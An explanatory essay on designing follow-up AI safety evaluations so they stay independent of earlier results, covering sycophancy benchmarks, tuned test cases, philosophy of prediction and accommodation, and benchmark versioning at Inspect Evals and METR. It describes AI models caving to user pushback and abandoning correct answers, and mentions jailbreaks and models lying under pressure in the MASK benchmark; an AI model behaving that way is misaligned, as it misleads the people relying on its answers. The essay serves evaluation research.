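# Keeping a follow-up AI safety evaluation independent of the study it follows

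## Parts of a safety benchmark and the purpose of a follow-up study

An AI safety benchmark is a standard set of tests that measures how often an AI model behaves in a harmful or undesirable way, such as helping with a crime or dropping a correct answer because the user objected to it. Developers run benchmarks before they release a model, and outside researchers and government institutes run them to compare models. Most benchmarks are eventually followed up, because models improve and critics find faults in the questions. A follow-up study is a new evaluation of the same behaviour that aims to replicate, extend or refine the earlier one.

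The people who design a follow-up have usually seen the earlier outputs, meaning the answers, transcripts and scores from the first study. This knowledge is useful, but it can also influence the new test. If a team writes its new cases around the old answers, the new result partly repeats the old one, and a reader who treats the two as separate evidence counts some of the first result twice. How much separation a team needs depends on the purpose of the follow-up and on which part of the benchmark the old answers could have influenced.

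### From a prompt to a score

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Several benchmarks measure it, including SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues released in 2025 and which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) later audited. Each test item is called a case. In the simplest version that Gupta and colleagues ran, the user asks a question with lettered options, and the model answers correctly, say with B. The user then sends a stock objection, calling the answer wrong, asking whether the model is sure and demanding the correct answer in a concise reply. The user gives no argument or evidence. The model replies again, and a script reads the letter from its reply. If the letter is no longer B, the case counts as a failure. After a few hundred questions, the score is the number of failures divided by the number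 of cases.

The protocol is everything about how a case is run: the wording of the prompts, the tools and settings, the number of attempts, the exclusions and the analysis. These choices can change the score substantially. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction on answer format from the objection to the opening question and reworded it slightly. On the same 36 questions, caving rose by 19.0 percentage points in one small model and fell by 7.8 in another. They also drew 20 replies per question, at a setting that lets replies vary. A model that caves one time in five will usually keep its original answer, so a tester who takes only its most likely reply would record no caving.

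The scorer turns an output into a score. A script can score lettered answers, but free-form answers need a human rater or a judge model, which is a second language model that grades replies against written instructions. According to *FIGS* (2026), SycEval uses GPT-4o as its judge and counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, including a change from wrong to right. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, keeps only multi-turn conversations in which the first answer was correct, so only the reversal of a right answer can count. Suppose a model first answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then under pushback abandons 14 of its right answers and corrects 12 of its 30 wrong ones. SycEval's rule gives 26 out of 100, or 26%, while counting only reversals of right answers gives 14 out of 70, or 20%, from the same transcripts. A judge model can also make mistakes. Gupta and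 colleagues checked theirs by having four people label 48 replies without seeing its verdicts, and found that the judge agreed with the majority at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

Two more parts of a benchmark, its split and its identity, are not visible in a single transcript. The split divides the cases by permitted use. Testers may use the development set to adjust prompts, settings and the scorer, but may use the test set only to produce the reported result. A benchmark's identity is the name and version under which people may compare its scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, warns that scores from older reports are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

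The terminology for the parts of a benchmark is not yet settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, counts scoring as part of the protocol. It deals mainly with capability tests and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, such as sycophancy benchmarks, so its advice applies to those only by analogy. For follow-up studies, it helps to treat the scorer as separate from the protocol, because a team can change one without changing the other.

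### Evaluation A and Evaluation B

Evaluation A is a hypothetical benchmark that tests whether an assistant abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. It has 40 scenario templates. In one of them, a user who claims to be a nurse disputes a correct statement about a medicine. Each template has 10 variants, which change the medicine, the tone and the wording.

| Part | Evaluation A |
|---|---|
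| Cases | 400 (40 templates with 10 variants each) |
| Split | All 400 are test cases |
| Protocol | The prompt holds a question, a correct answer already in place as the assistant's own, and one message of pushback; the assistant replies once |
| Scorer | A judge model with a written rubric; a reply fails if it gives up the correct answer |
| Identity | Evaluation A, version 1.0 |

Because the prompt gives the correct answer, the assistant has a correct answer to abandon in every case, and all 400 cases count. It fails 80 of them, so the team reports a 20% failure rate. The assistant may have failed every variant of 8 templates and none of the others, or 2 variants of each of the 40 templates. The team reads the transcripts to find out which, as any careful team would. Then the same people start planning Evaluation B.

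### What is commonly wrong with safety benchmarks

Evaluation A would look ordinary among real benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched a preprint server and major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers whose title or abstract paired "benchmark" with a word such as safety, bias, privacy or adversarial. They then read the abstracts and kept the papers that introduced a safety benchmark, broadly defined to include fairness and privacy. Two team members coded ten items as a trial and compared their results. The whole team then divided up the material, and a second member checked each coding. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

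Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that were already well understood, with triggers fixed in advance. In 166 (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail proportion, which counts a trivial lapse the same as a dangerous one. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Most benchmarks (186, or 89%) use fixed data, and 143 (68%) look at a single turn of conversation. Nearly all (198, or 94%) acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

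Only 79 benchmarks (38%) tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and only 72 (34%) specify which risks they cover. When a definition is loose, its meaning depends on the test cases and how they are scored. For example, "abandons a correct answer" comes to mean whatever the 400 cases and their rubric treat as abandonment. A follow-up team that writes new cases while looking at the old transcripts can shift that meaning without noticing. Careful records can partly address this problem. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers record system prompts, judge versions and rubrics word for word, since even a small change to a prompt may substantially alter a safety judgment.

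The paper treats these percentages as indicative trends. Its sample grew until no new patterns appeared, a method that captures the variety of benchmarks better than it estimates proportions. The figures can support words like "most" and "few", but they are not reliable to the second digit. They also don't show how many of the benchmarks were developed from earlier models' answers, which would be the most useful figure here.

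### Four purposes, and which of them need independence

Suppose the team wants to check whether the 20% figure replicates. It writes new cases of the same kind and runs the assistant on them with the same protocol and scorer. Replication needs more independence than any other use of a follow-up, because a replication is informative only if its result could have been different. If the team keeps or drops new cases based on how some model answers them, it partly determines the result in advance.

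Even a clean repeat can leave much unexplained. On mathematics problems, SycEval found that models caved more often when the objection came before their answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%). Gupta and colleagues ran the comparison on other questions with a small open model and found a much larger gap in the same direction, 31.4 percentage points. Because the questions, answer format, model and mix of objections had all changed together, nobody can tell which of them made the gap larger.

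Extending a finding means taking it to situations that the earlier study did not cover. Sycophancy research has several examples. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) pairs the older are-you-sure test with ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests whether models validate a user's feelings and framing in moral and personal questions. SYCON Bench, another successor, counts the rounds of pushback a model withstands before it concedes. Gupta and colleagues included a smaller extension in their audit of SycEval. They noticed that at the two weakest of SycEval's four strengths of objection, the early objection named a rival answer and the late one did not. When they named a rival answer in both, the effect of timing reversed in three of five model conditions. The gap between early and late objections had replicated, but this better-controlled test did not support timing as the explanation.

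That flaw was visible in the prompt templates before anyone looked at an answer, but an idea for an extension may also come from earlier outputs. If A's transcripts suggest that the assistant gives in mostly to users who claim expertise, the team can make expertise the subject of Evaluation B. The cases that test the idea need to be independent of those transcripts, because otherwise the team would be using the same evidence to form the idea and to confirm it.

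Building harder cases is different because the method uses earlier results. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models. In a sample of 60 benchmarks, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) classed as saturated 42.9% of those released within the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The usual response is to build a harder replacement, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that these replacements have different goals and do not share one scale of difficulty.

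OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that recent models passed its standard tests for disallowed content almost perfectly, so it turned to a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, on which it expected lower scores. It built that set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, and a team has to see the old scores anyway to know that the old set has become too easy. But the new score no longer estimates how often the failure occurs in use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model fails about 18% of the hard harassment cases, while a separate estimate on representative traffic, which OpenAI describes as experimental, puts potential violations of the harassment policy at about 0.056% of conversation turns. A team that wants a failure rate, or a fair comparison between older and newer models, needs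 cases that were not selected or written based on any model's failures. Evaluation A's 20% failure rate still leaves room to measure improvement, so its team has no pressing reason to build a harder set.

Checking whether known failures have been fixed does not require independence from the original study, because the check has to reuse the cases that failed. Software engineers call this regression testing, and OpenAI does it with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) from earlier testing periods. For Evaluation A, the team would rerun the 80 failed cases on both the retrained assistant and the old one, because replies vary and the old assistant would pass some of them on a second try. If the new assistant passes 76 of the 80 and the old one passes 15, the repair has worked on those cases. This result would not show whether the repair works on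 other cases, which is especially important to check if the developers trained on the 80.

OpenAI's handling of sycophancy in 2025 illustrates the difference. After withdrawing an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, the company trained the successor to be less sycophantic and tested it on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI then examined a random sample of replies from live traffic. Preliminary tests showed that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The traffic figures are better evidence that the fix worked beyond the test set, because those conversations weren't chosen for their potential to provoke a bad response.

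Using one set of cases for two purposes can make a follow-up misleading. For example, a team might reword the 80 cases that failed in Evaluation A, mix them with new ones in Evaluation B, and report the overall failure rate as a replication of the original 20%. Every case would look new, but much of the failure rate would come from cases that had already failed in Evaluation A.

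## What it means for a new evaluation to be independent of an earlier one

Some cases in that version of Evaluation B were reworded old failures, but nobody could tell this from reading it. Cases written from transcripts can look as new as cases drawn from a list of medicines. Independence depends on how a team made its choices, so a reader has to learn about it from the team's records.

### Independence as information flow

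A design choice is independent of earlier outputs if the procedure for making it did not use them. The choice can be as small as the medicine named in one prompt or as large as the rule for what counts as a failure. The test is whether the choice would have been the same if the assistant had failed a different 80 cases in Evaluation A, or only 10, or none. If the team draws the medicines for Evaluation B at random from a national formulary, it would have drawn the same ones whatever the earlier results, so the choice is independent. If it writes 60 cases about nurses because the nurse template did badly, the choice is dependent, because different transcripts would have led to different cases.

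Independence must be judged separately for each design choice, since evaluation B can have independent cases but a dependent scorer. For example, the team might draw every case at random but loosen the rubric because A's judge model had failed some replies that a human reader would pass. The looser rubric may well be better, but B's scores would then depend partly on A's replies.

Information about A's outputs can also reach the case writers through other people. If a colleague reads A's transcripts and writes a one-page brief telling the writers to concentrate on users who claim expertise, their cases depend on the outputs even if they never open a transcript. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies a general form of this problem, in which an analyst keeps choosing new questions after seeing earlier answers from the same data.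 Its solution restricts the answers the analyst receives, not what she does with them. The data holder adds noise to the answers to satisfy differential privacy, which requires that changing any single record barely alters the probability of any answer. Anything the analyst works out from those answers has the same protection. Limiting what the case writers receive is likewise safer than asking them to ignore what they have read. A rounded failure rate doesn't carry the guarantee of differential privacy, but it reveals far less than a folder of transcripts.

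### Contamination, clustering, outside testers and recency

People also use "independent" and "fresh" for several other properties of a test, and a follow-up can have any of them without being independent of earlier outputs.

Training on the test passes information from the cases into the model. If writers draft Evaluation B without seeing any output and post it online, a developer may then include it in training data. The cases are still independent of A, but the new model's score may reflect memory. Keeping the cases secret from every developer prevents training on the test, but it doesn't prevent a writer from tuning a case by reworking it ten times against an old assistant.

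Statistical independence between cases affects the precision of a score. The ten nurse variants in Evaluation A share most of their wording, so an assistant that fails one will probably fail others. If all 400 results were unrelated, the standard error of the 20% figure (the typical size of its chance error) would be 2 percentage points. If the variants of each template always passed or failed together, A would effectively have 40 cases, and the standard error would be about 6.3 points. This kind of independence is separate from independence from an earlier study. A team that writes every template blind can still produce clustered results, and another team could write 400 unrelated prompts but keep each one because an old assistant failed it.

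Having a separate organisation run the test makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. But if that organisation builds its test cases from the developer's transcripts, the cases still depend on the earlier study. A colleague of the original team who has seen none of the outputs is better placed to write independent cases.

How recently a case was written is an equally unreliable guide to its independence. A case that someone wrote last week from old transcripts is still dependent, and one written before Evaluation A ran is independent even if it has sat unused since. Philosophers of science made a similar correction. Early writers, including Karl Popper, said that a theory predicted a fact only if the theory came before the fact was known. Later writers asked whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. For example, astronomers knew about the slow shift in Mercury's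 orbit well before general relativity, but Einstein seemingly did not use it to build the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, considers the later definition clearly preferable, because whatever makes prediction valuable is also present when a theorist knew a fact but did not use it.

### Four degrees of contact

A team can't always tell whether it used its knowledge of the earlier study in designing the new evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the same difficulty for theorists, noting that someone who already knows a result may unconsciously tailor a theory to it. It is easier to establish whether a team had contact with the earlier outputs than whether it used them, and there are roughly four degrees of contact.

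Almost everyone who plans a follow-up knows the headline result, which is usually the reason for the follow-up. A writer who knows only that the assistant failed 20% of Evaluation A can't tell which cases it failed, so can't target them. But the number can still influence broad choices, such as how forceful to make the pushback, and how hard the team looks for mistakes. A team that expects 20% will probably recheck its rubric if it gets 45%, but not if it gets 21%.

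When the writers read the transcripts, they learn that the assistant gave in to nurses and held firm with students, and they tend to write more of their new cases about nurses. This pattern may be partly a real weakness and partly chance in a single run, and one set of transcripts is not enough to separate the two. Still, nobody yet knows how any model will answer the new cases, so the results can surprise the team.

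Running draft cases on earlier models removes much of that uncertainty. A trial run is useful because it can expose prompts that break or replies that the judge can't grade. It need not bias the selection if the team decides beforehand which faults justify a change and keeps every other draft unchanged. But the writers still learn how each draft scored, and outsiders have only their word that they dropped a draft for its grammar rather than its score.

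A new evaluation is least independent when its team edits or drops cases until the earlier models give a wanted answer. For example, a writer sends the nurse prompt and the assistant holds firm. She makes the nurse more insistent and tries again until the assistant gives in on the fourth version, which she adds to the set. A case is tuned if a team wrote, edited, kept or dropped it because of how some model answered it. When the team later runs the same assistant on the finished set, its failure on this tuned case mostly reflects the writer's decision to stop at version four.

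### The argument against tuned cases

The objection to tuned cases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score generalises beyond its own cases only if the team would have chosen the same cases however the models' chance errors had fallen.
2. A team that tunes its cases would have chosen differently if those errors had fallen differently.
3. Related models share failures, so tuning on one model also affects the scores of others.
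4. Therefore, a score on tuned cases misstates how models behave in general.

A model's true failure rate on a case is how often it would fail that case over a very large number of runs. A single run records either a failure or a pass, and chance error is the difference between that result and the true rate. These errors tend to cancel out if the team picks its cases without looking at results, but if it keeps the cases that failed, it collects unlucky runs along with hard prompts. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that when an analyst fixes a quantity in advance, its average over a random sample is very likely to be close to its true average, but that this assurance is lost if she can choose the quantity after looking at the sample. A benchmark team that decides which results to average after seeing them is in the same position.

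The requirement that cases be insensitive to chance errors is too strict. A tuned set could match general behaviour by luck, and a team that kept a record of every discarded draft might correct for the selection. Dwork and colleagues also prove that an analyst can safely base new questions on earlier answers if she sees the data only through a differentially private procedure. It is more defensible to say that without independence, the ordinary margin of error no longer applies and the team must give another reason to trust the score.

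A test set can meet this requirement and still be unrepresentative. Suppose the team runs every draft 1,000 times on the old assistant and keeps those it fails more than half the time. Chance has almost no influence on this selection, so the team would choose nearly the same cases if it repeated the runs. But the selected prompts are hard ones, so the old assistant's score on them will overstate how often it gives in to pushback generally. Rerunning the finished set removes the effect of lucky and unlucky runs, but it doesn't make the prompts more typical. A team that wants a general failure rate therefore has to select prompts without using the outputs at all.

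Whether a tuned set would have been different if the assistant had made different errors depends partly on why the team changed it. Suppose the assistant fails a question about a maximum dose, and the writer finds that the dose in the prompt is out of date and deletes the case. She would have deleted any case where she noticed this mistake, but she checked this one only because the assistant failed it. Any cases with out-of-date doses that the assistant passed stay in the set, so after many such deletions the failure rate is too low. The remedy is to check every case for the same fault.

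Making the assistant give the same reply every time doesn't solve the problem either. This removes random variation between runs, but the reply can still depend on incidental details of wording, such as the formatting instruction that Gupta and colleagues moved and reworded. A writer who tries four wordings and keeps the one that produces a failure is selecting among such details.

There is some direct evidence that related models share failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. In data from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of such questions. One of them handles images as well as text and appears to build on the other. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although the paper found no publicly stated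 link between them. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, which matters because follow-ups usually test newer and better models.

These figures describe which wrong answers two models give when both are wrong. For tuning, it matters more whether one model tends to fail the cases that another failed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 568 forecasting questions with yes-or-no outcomes, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect correlation. However, this measure makes the models look more alike than they are, because it defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who ignored the questions and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated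 errors. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the models' training data.

Neither study tested whether assistants abandon correct answers under pressure, but a team can check on its own cases whether two assistants share failures of this kind. It could run a second assistant on all 400 cases of Evaluation A. If the second assistant fails 20% overall but 50% of the 80 cases the first failed, the two share failures, and cases tuned on the first will probably be unusually hard for the second. If it also fails 20% of those 80, there is no sign of sharing, and its score on the tuned cases may be fair. Comparing the two assistants would still be unfair, because the team would have chosen the cases based on the first assistant's failures.

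So the conclusion holds for general failure rates, and the size of the error depends on how the team selected cases and how much the models have in common. The direction of the error depends on the answer the team wanted, since keeping failures makes the rate too high and keeping passes makes it too low. If the team adjusts cases until the old assistant fails 20% of them, the result will be near 20% whether or not the original finding would have replicated. The conclusion doesn't apply to claims that a weakness exists. If a tuned prompt gets the assistant to abandon a correct answer about a dose, the assistant can fail in that way, however long the writer searched for the prompt.

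### Prediction, accommodation and severe tests

This all assumes that how a team arrived at its cases affects what the score shows. Philosophers have argued for almost two centuries about the equivalent assumption for scientific theories. They say that a theory accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Like a theorist who accommodates data, a team that tunes its test arranges the fit, but it does so by changing the test, and thereby the data, rather than the theory.

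John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought it made no difference whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for it, and that reason is what makes it more credible. Colin Howson gave a simple counterexample to the idea that data can't support a hypothesis built from them. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them. Evaluation A's 20% is an estimate of this kind, if its cases are a fair sample of pushback.

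Alan Musgrave raised a different difficulty, which Worrall (2006) takes seriously in *Theory-Confirmation and History*. If support depends on what evidence a scientist used, two scientists who reach the same theory by different routes will have different amounts of evidence for it, which Musgrave regarded as absurd. Worrall's mature answer is that use matters as a sign of a logical fact, whether anyone needed the evidence to arrive at the theory. Evidence that a theorist did not use to build a theory is called use-novel.

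In Worrall's example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist passes sodium light through two slits, measures the bright and dark bands, and calculates the wavelength from them. The bands support that wavelength, assuming light is a wave, but they don't support the wave theory itself. A single-slit experiment can then test the theory with that wavelength, because the physicist didn't use its result to calculate the value. In a follow-up evaluation, the forcefulness of the pushback can play the same role as the wavelength. If the team adjusts it until the old assistant fails 20% of the cases, that 20% isn't independent evidence, because the team used it to set the forcefulness. A result from another assistant is more like the single-slit result, to the extent that the two assistants don't share failures.

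Patrick Maher defended prediction with a story about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites them, and says that the next will be heads. Another calls all 100 before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person about the last toss, and Maher argues that this is because her success is evidence of a reliable method. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* denies that the time order itself matters in this story. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Now the two people seem about equally trustworthy, because anyone can see the pattern. Test sets can have visible patterns too. If a team combines every medicine on one published list with every tone on another, it has little room to pick individual cases, so the history of those cases matters less, provided that nobody chose the lists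 for their results.

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, asks how likely a test was to reveal an error, rather than whether its data had already been used. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. Reusing data only sometimes undermines severity. A researcher uses the same data to construct a 95% confidence interval and to support it, yet the method misses the true value only 5% of the time. But if she keeps collecting data until the interval excludes zero, then under standard assumptions she will eventually succeed even if the true value is zero, so the nominal 95% is wrong. Mayo calls this "trying and trying again", and it closely resembles rewriting a prompt until the assistant fails.

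Severity also helps with cases that a team drops after seeing the results. During the solar eclipse of 1919, two expeditions photographed starlight passing the sun to test general relativity. One set of images appeared to contradict the theory, and the astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision because the data themselves can be good evidence that an instrument has failed. The philosopher Robert Hudson replied that there were legitimate reasons at the time to doubt that the mirror was at fault. A benchmark team that drops an inconvenient case as broken faces the same dispute, and its decision is much easier to defend if someone who hasn't seen the score can easily see the fault.

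*Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* disputes replacing use-novelty with severity. It grants that data can sometimes severely test a hypothesis built from them, but denies that severity fits our intuitions about good tests any better than use-novelty does. A case rewritten until a model fails meets neither criterion as a test of the model's general failure rate, because the team used the failure to build the case and would have found a failure at almost any general rate.

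According to Dellsén, one advantage of accommodation is that nobody can have doctored data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. If A's team thought of its idea about expert users only after the transcripts were complete, nobody falsified the transcripts to support it. This reason for trusting A's transcripts does not apply to cases written afterwards.

### Two teams with identical test sets

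In a hypothetical example, two teams publish the same 100 test cases, word for word. The blind team wrote its cases from a broad list of everyday questions and common objections, without seeing any model's output. The tuning team wrote 500 drafts from a similar list and ran them on an assistant. It kept 50 that the assistant failed and 50 that the assistant passed, because it wanted a score in the middle of the scale. Both teams then test that assistant. If the assistant always gives the same reply to the same prompt, both report a failure rate of 50%.

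The two results describe those 100 prompts equally well, but they differ as evidence about everyday pushback. Suppose the assistant gives in to only 20% of it. If the blind team's cases are a fair and unclustered sample, its chance of seeing 50 or more failures was less than one in a billion. The tuning team would have expected about 100 failures among its 500 drafts, twice as many as it needed, so it would almost certainly have reported 50% anyway, as it would have if the true rate were 40% or 80%. Only the blind result therefore tests the claim that the rate is above 20%, and it tests that claim severely.

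The tuning team's 400 discarded drafts are an objective difference between the teams' tests. Someone who agrees with Keynes or Howson might object that the prompts and replies are the same, so any difference must be in the teams' minds. Mayo, however, treats selection effects in general as objective properties of a test, much like sample size. In the example with a true rate of 20%, anyone who obtained all 500 drafts could count roughly 100 failures and recover the right figure.

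A reader who has both reports, but not the discarded drafts, can rely on the 50% because she knows that a blind procedure produced this exact set. The tuning team's report adds nothing to her confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reached a related conclusion about theories. If two scientists propose the same theory, and one of them predicted data that the other accommodated, an onlooker who can examine the theory learns nothing more from its history. But if she doesn't know which theories they proposed or how they built them, successful prediction counts in the predictor's favour, because the other scientist may have fitted noise.

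Benchmark readers are usually closer to the onlooker who lacks that knowledge, even when they can see every case. They can judge a theory's simplicity by examining it, but they can't tell from reading 100 prompts how typical those prompts are of everyday pushback. There is also normally no blind team whose identical set would be evidence that the prompts are typical, so readers have to rely on the history of the cases.

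## When a revised benchmark counts as a different benchmark

To look up the history of a set of cases, a reader has to know which version produced the score. Teams often revise a benchmark after releasing it, and each time they must decide whether to keep its name. The old score of 20% is still valid if Evaluation A's team fixes a spelling mistake in one prompt. But if the team rewrites half the prompts, the same assistant may get a different score, and a reader who sees both scores under one name will think the assistant changed.

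### A test for identity

Two versions of a benchmark are the same only if every model would get the same score on both, averaged over many runs, since a model's score varies a little between runs of an identical test. If a revision raises one model's score by five points and lowers another's by five, the models' average score stays the same but the comparison between them changes.

A corrected answer key normally fails this test. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a fault in its automatic grading of one problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch adjusted the scores of five entries for OpenAI models that had solved the problem. The scores of models that had failed it did not change. Epoch publishes two of the 50 problems and scores models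 on the other 48, so one problem is worth about two percentage points.

Removing a case usually matters less. If the team deletes one of Evaluation A's 400 cases, the 20% becomes 19.8% if the assistant had failed that case and 20.05% if it had passed. Removing many cases can affect one model far more than the rest. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reports a 50% time horizon for each model. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks on which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public. Most results moved by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing a few optimisation tasks on which this model did unusually well.

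A new judge model can change the score even when every reply stays the same, and a new prompt template can change the replies. When Gupta and colleagues moved and reworded a formatting instruction, caving rose in one model and fell in another, so no single adjustment could convert the old scores into new ones. But renaming a parameter from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" while keeping its value leaves the benchmark the same, because the model receives the same prompts under the same conditions.

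Taken literally, the test would turn almost every correction into a new benchmark. A team can avoid this by setting a tolerance in advance, such as half a percentage point for Evaluation A, whose standard error is at least two points. Revisions that change the score by less than the tolerance then need only a changelog entry. Equal scores don't prove that two versions are the same. A team could make the pushback more forceful and the questions easier until the old assistant failed 20% of each version, and another assistant might still score quite differently on them.

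### How Inspect Evals numbers its versions

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 evaluations that run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. Its maintainers track changes that affect scores separately from changes that affect only how people run the test. Under the scheme in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, each evaluation's version combines a whole number and a capital letter, such as 3-D, starting at 1-A.

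The maintainers raise the version number, N, whenever a change could make the same model's results incomparable across versions, such as new scoring rules, data or prompts, or a bug fix that affects results. They advance the letter, X, when a change could break users' commands. For example, renaming "max_toks" breaks commands that use the old name, so 3-D becomes 3-E. Adding an optional setting also advances X, because an older version would reject a command that uses it. A single change can require both, taking 1-C to 2-D.

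The number N and the letter X never return to an earlier value. A scoring fix changes 1-C to 2-C, never to 2-A, because the fix doesn't change the interface. If the letter went back to A, users might expect commands from the original version to work again. Users can check N alone to see whether two scores are comparable, and X alone to see whether their commands need updating.

The maintainers use MASK at version 2-A as their example. MASK is an honesty benchmark of 1,000 records that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. The changelog in Inspect Evals' *MASK* shows that version 2-A, from 13 February 2026, only moved the evaluation from an older numbering style to the new one, so the 2 doesn't mean that the scoring had just changed.

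By 15 April, MASK had reached version 5-E. The first change, to 2-B, only renamed a label in the code. The next, to 3-C, changed both the number and the letter. MASK asks a model several times, without pressure, what it believes, to establish whether it has a consistent belief that it could later contradict. In some of these checks, the old code treated a reply with no clear belief as a contradiction. The new code ignored such replies and gave users a setting for a stricter rule. Two more scoring fixes produced 4-C and 5-C, and changes to the settings moved the letter from C to E. Scores from 2-A and 2-B are therefore comparable, but 2-B and 3-C can give different scores for identical replies.

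A higher N is only a warning that scores may not be comparable across versions, and it sometimes covers scores that the change didn't affect. The fix in 4-C corrected the accuracy score, which MASK reports alongside honesty, so honesty scores from 3-C and 4-C should still be comparable. N also doesn't show how large a change was, which can only be measured by running the same model on both versions.

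### Bridge runs and withdrawn models

A bridge run tests the same models on the old and new versions, which shows how the two scales relate. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two ways to restore a fair comparison after N has changed. Testers can run the older models on the new version, or install the old version and run the newer models on it. Both cost money, especially when the models carry out long tasks.

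A small bridge run, which tests the same model on both versions of a benchmark, may not show whether the revision changed the scores. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives results for GPT-4o on two versions of MLE-bench, which enters models in machine-learning competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 18.2% of competitions on version 3-A and 31.8% on version 4-B, and the documentation attributes the increase to the extra time that version 4-B allowed. However, the standard errors, 8.2 and 9.9 percentage points, imply only about 22 competitions, so the difference is between 4 medals and 7 and could easily be due to chance.

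A bridge run also can't include a model that its developer has withdrawn. If the testers saved the model's replies, they can rescore them with a corrected answer key or a new judge and leave out cases that the new version dropped, but they can't get its answers to new cases or new prompts. They can still compare newer models fairly with the withdrawn model's old score by running them on the old version, provided that version still works and its cases haven't entered the newer models' training data.

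Estimating the missing score is risky because it assumes that the revision would have affected all the models alike, and METR's results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. A team would be making this assumption if it added five points to the withdrawn model's old score because every remaining model scored five points higher on the new version.

### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its first set of time-horizon tasks, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to Inspect from testing software of its own. It published old and new results for these models:

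| Model | Time Horizon 1 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

The rise for Claude Opus 4.5 is small beside its uncertainty, since even the narrower interval on the new tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The new software probably didn't cause the rise, because the old tasks on that software gave 270 minutes. The revision had a larger effect on the trend across models. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131. Part of that apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. METR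 thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better set.

Time Horizon 1.1 is a different benchmark by the identity test, and METR treats it as one. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the two series separately, under different names.

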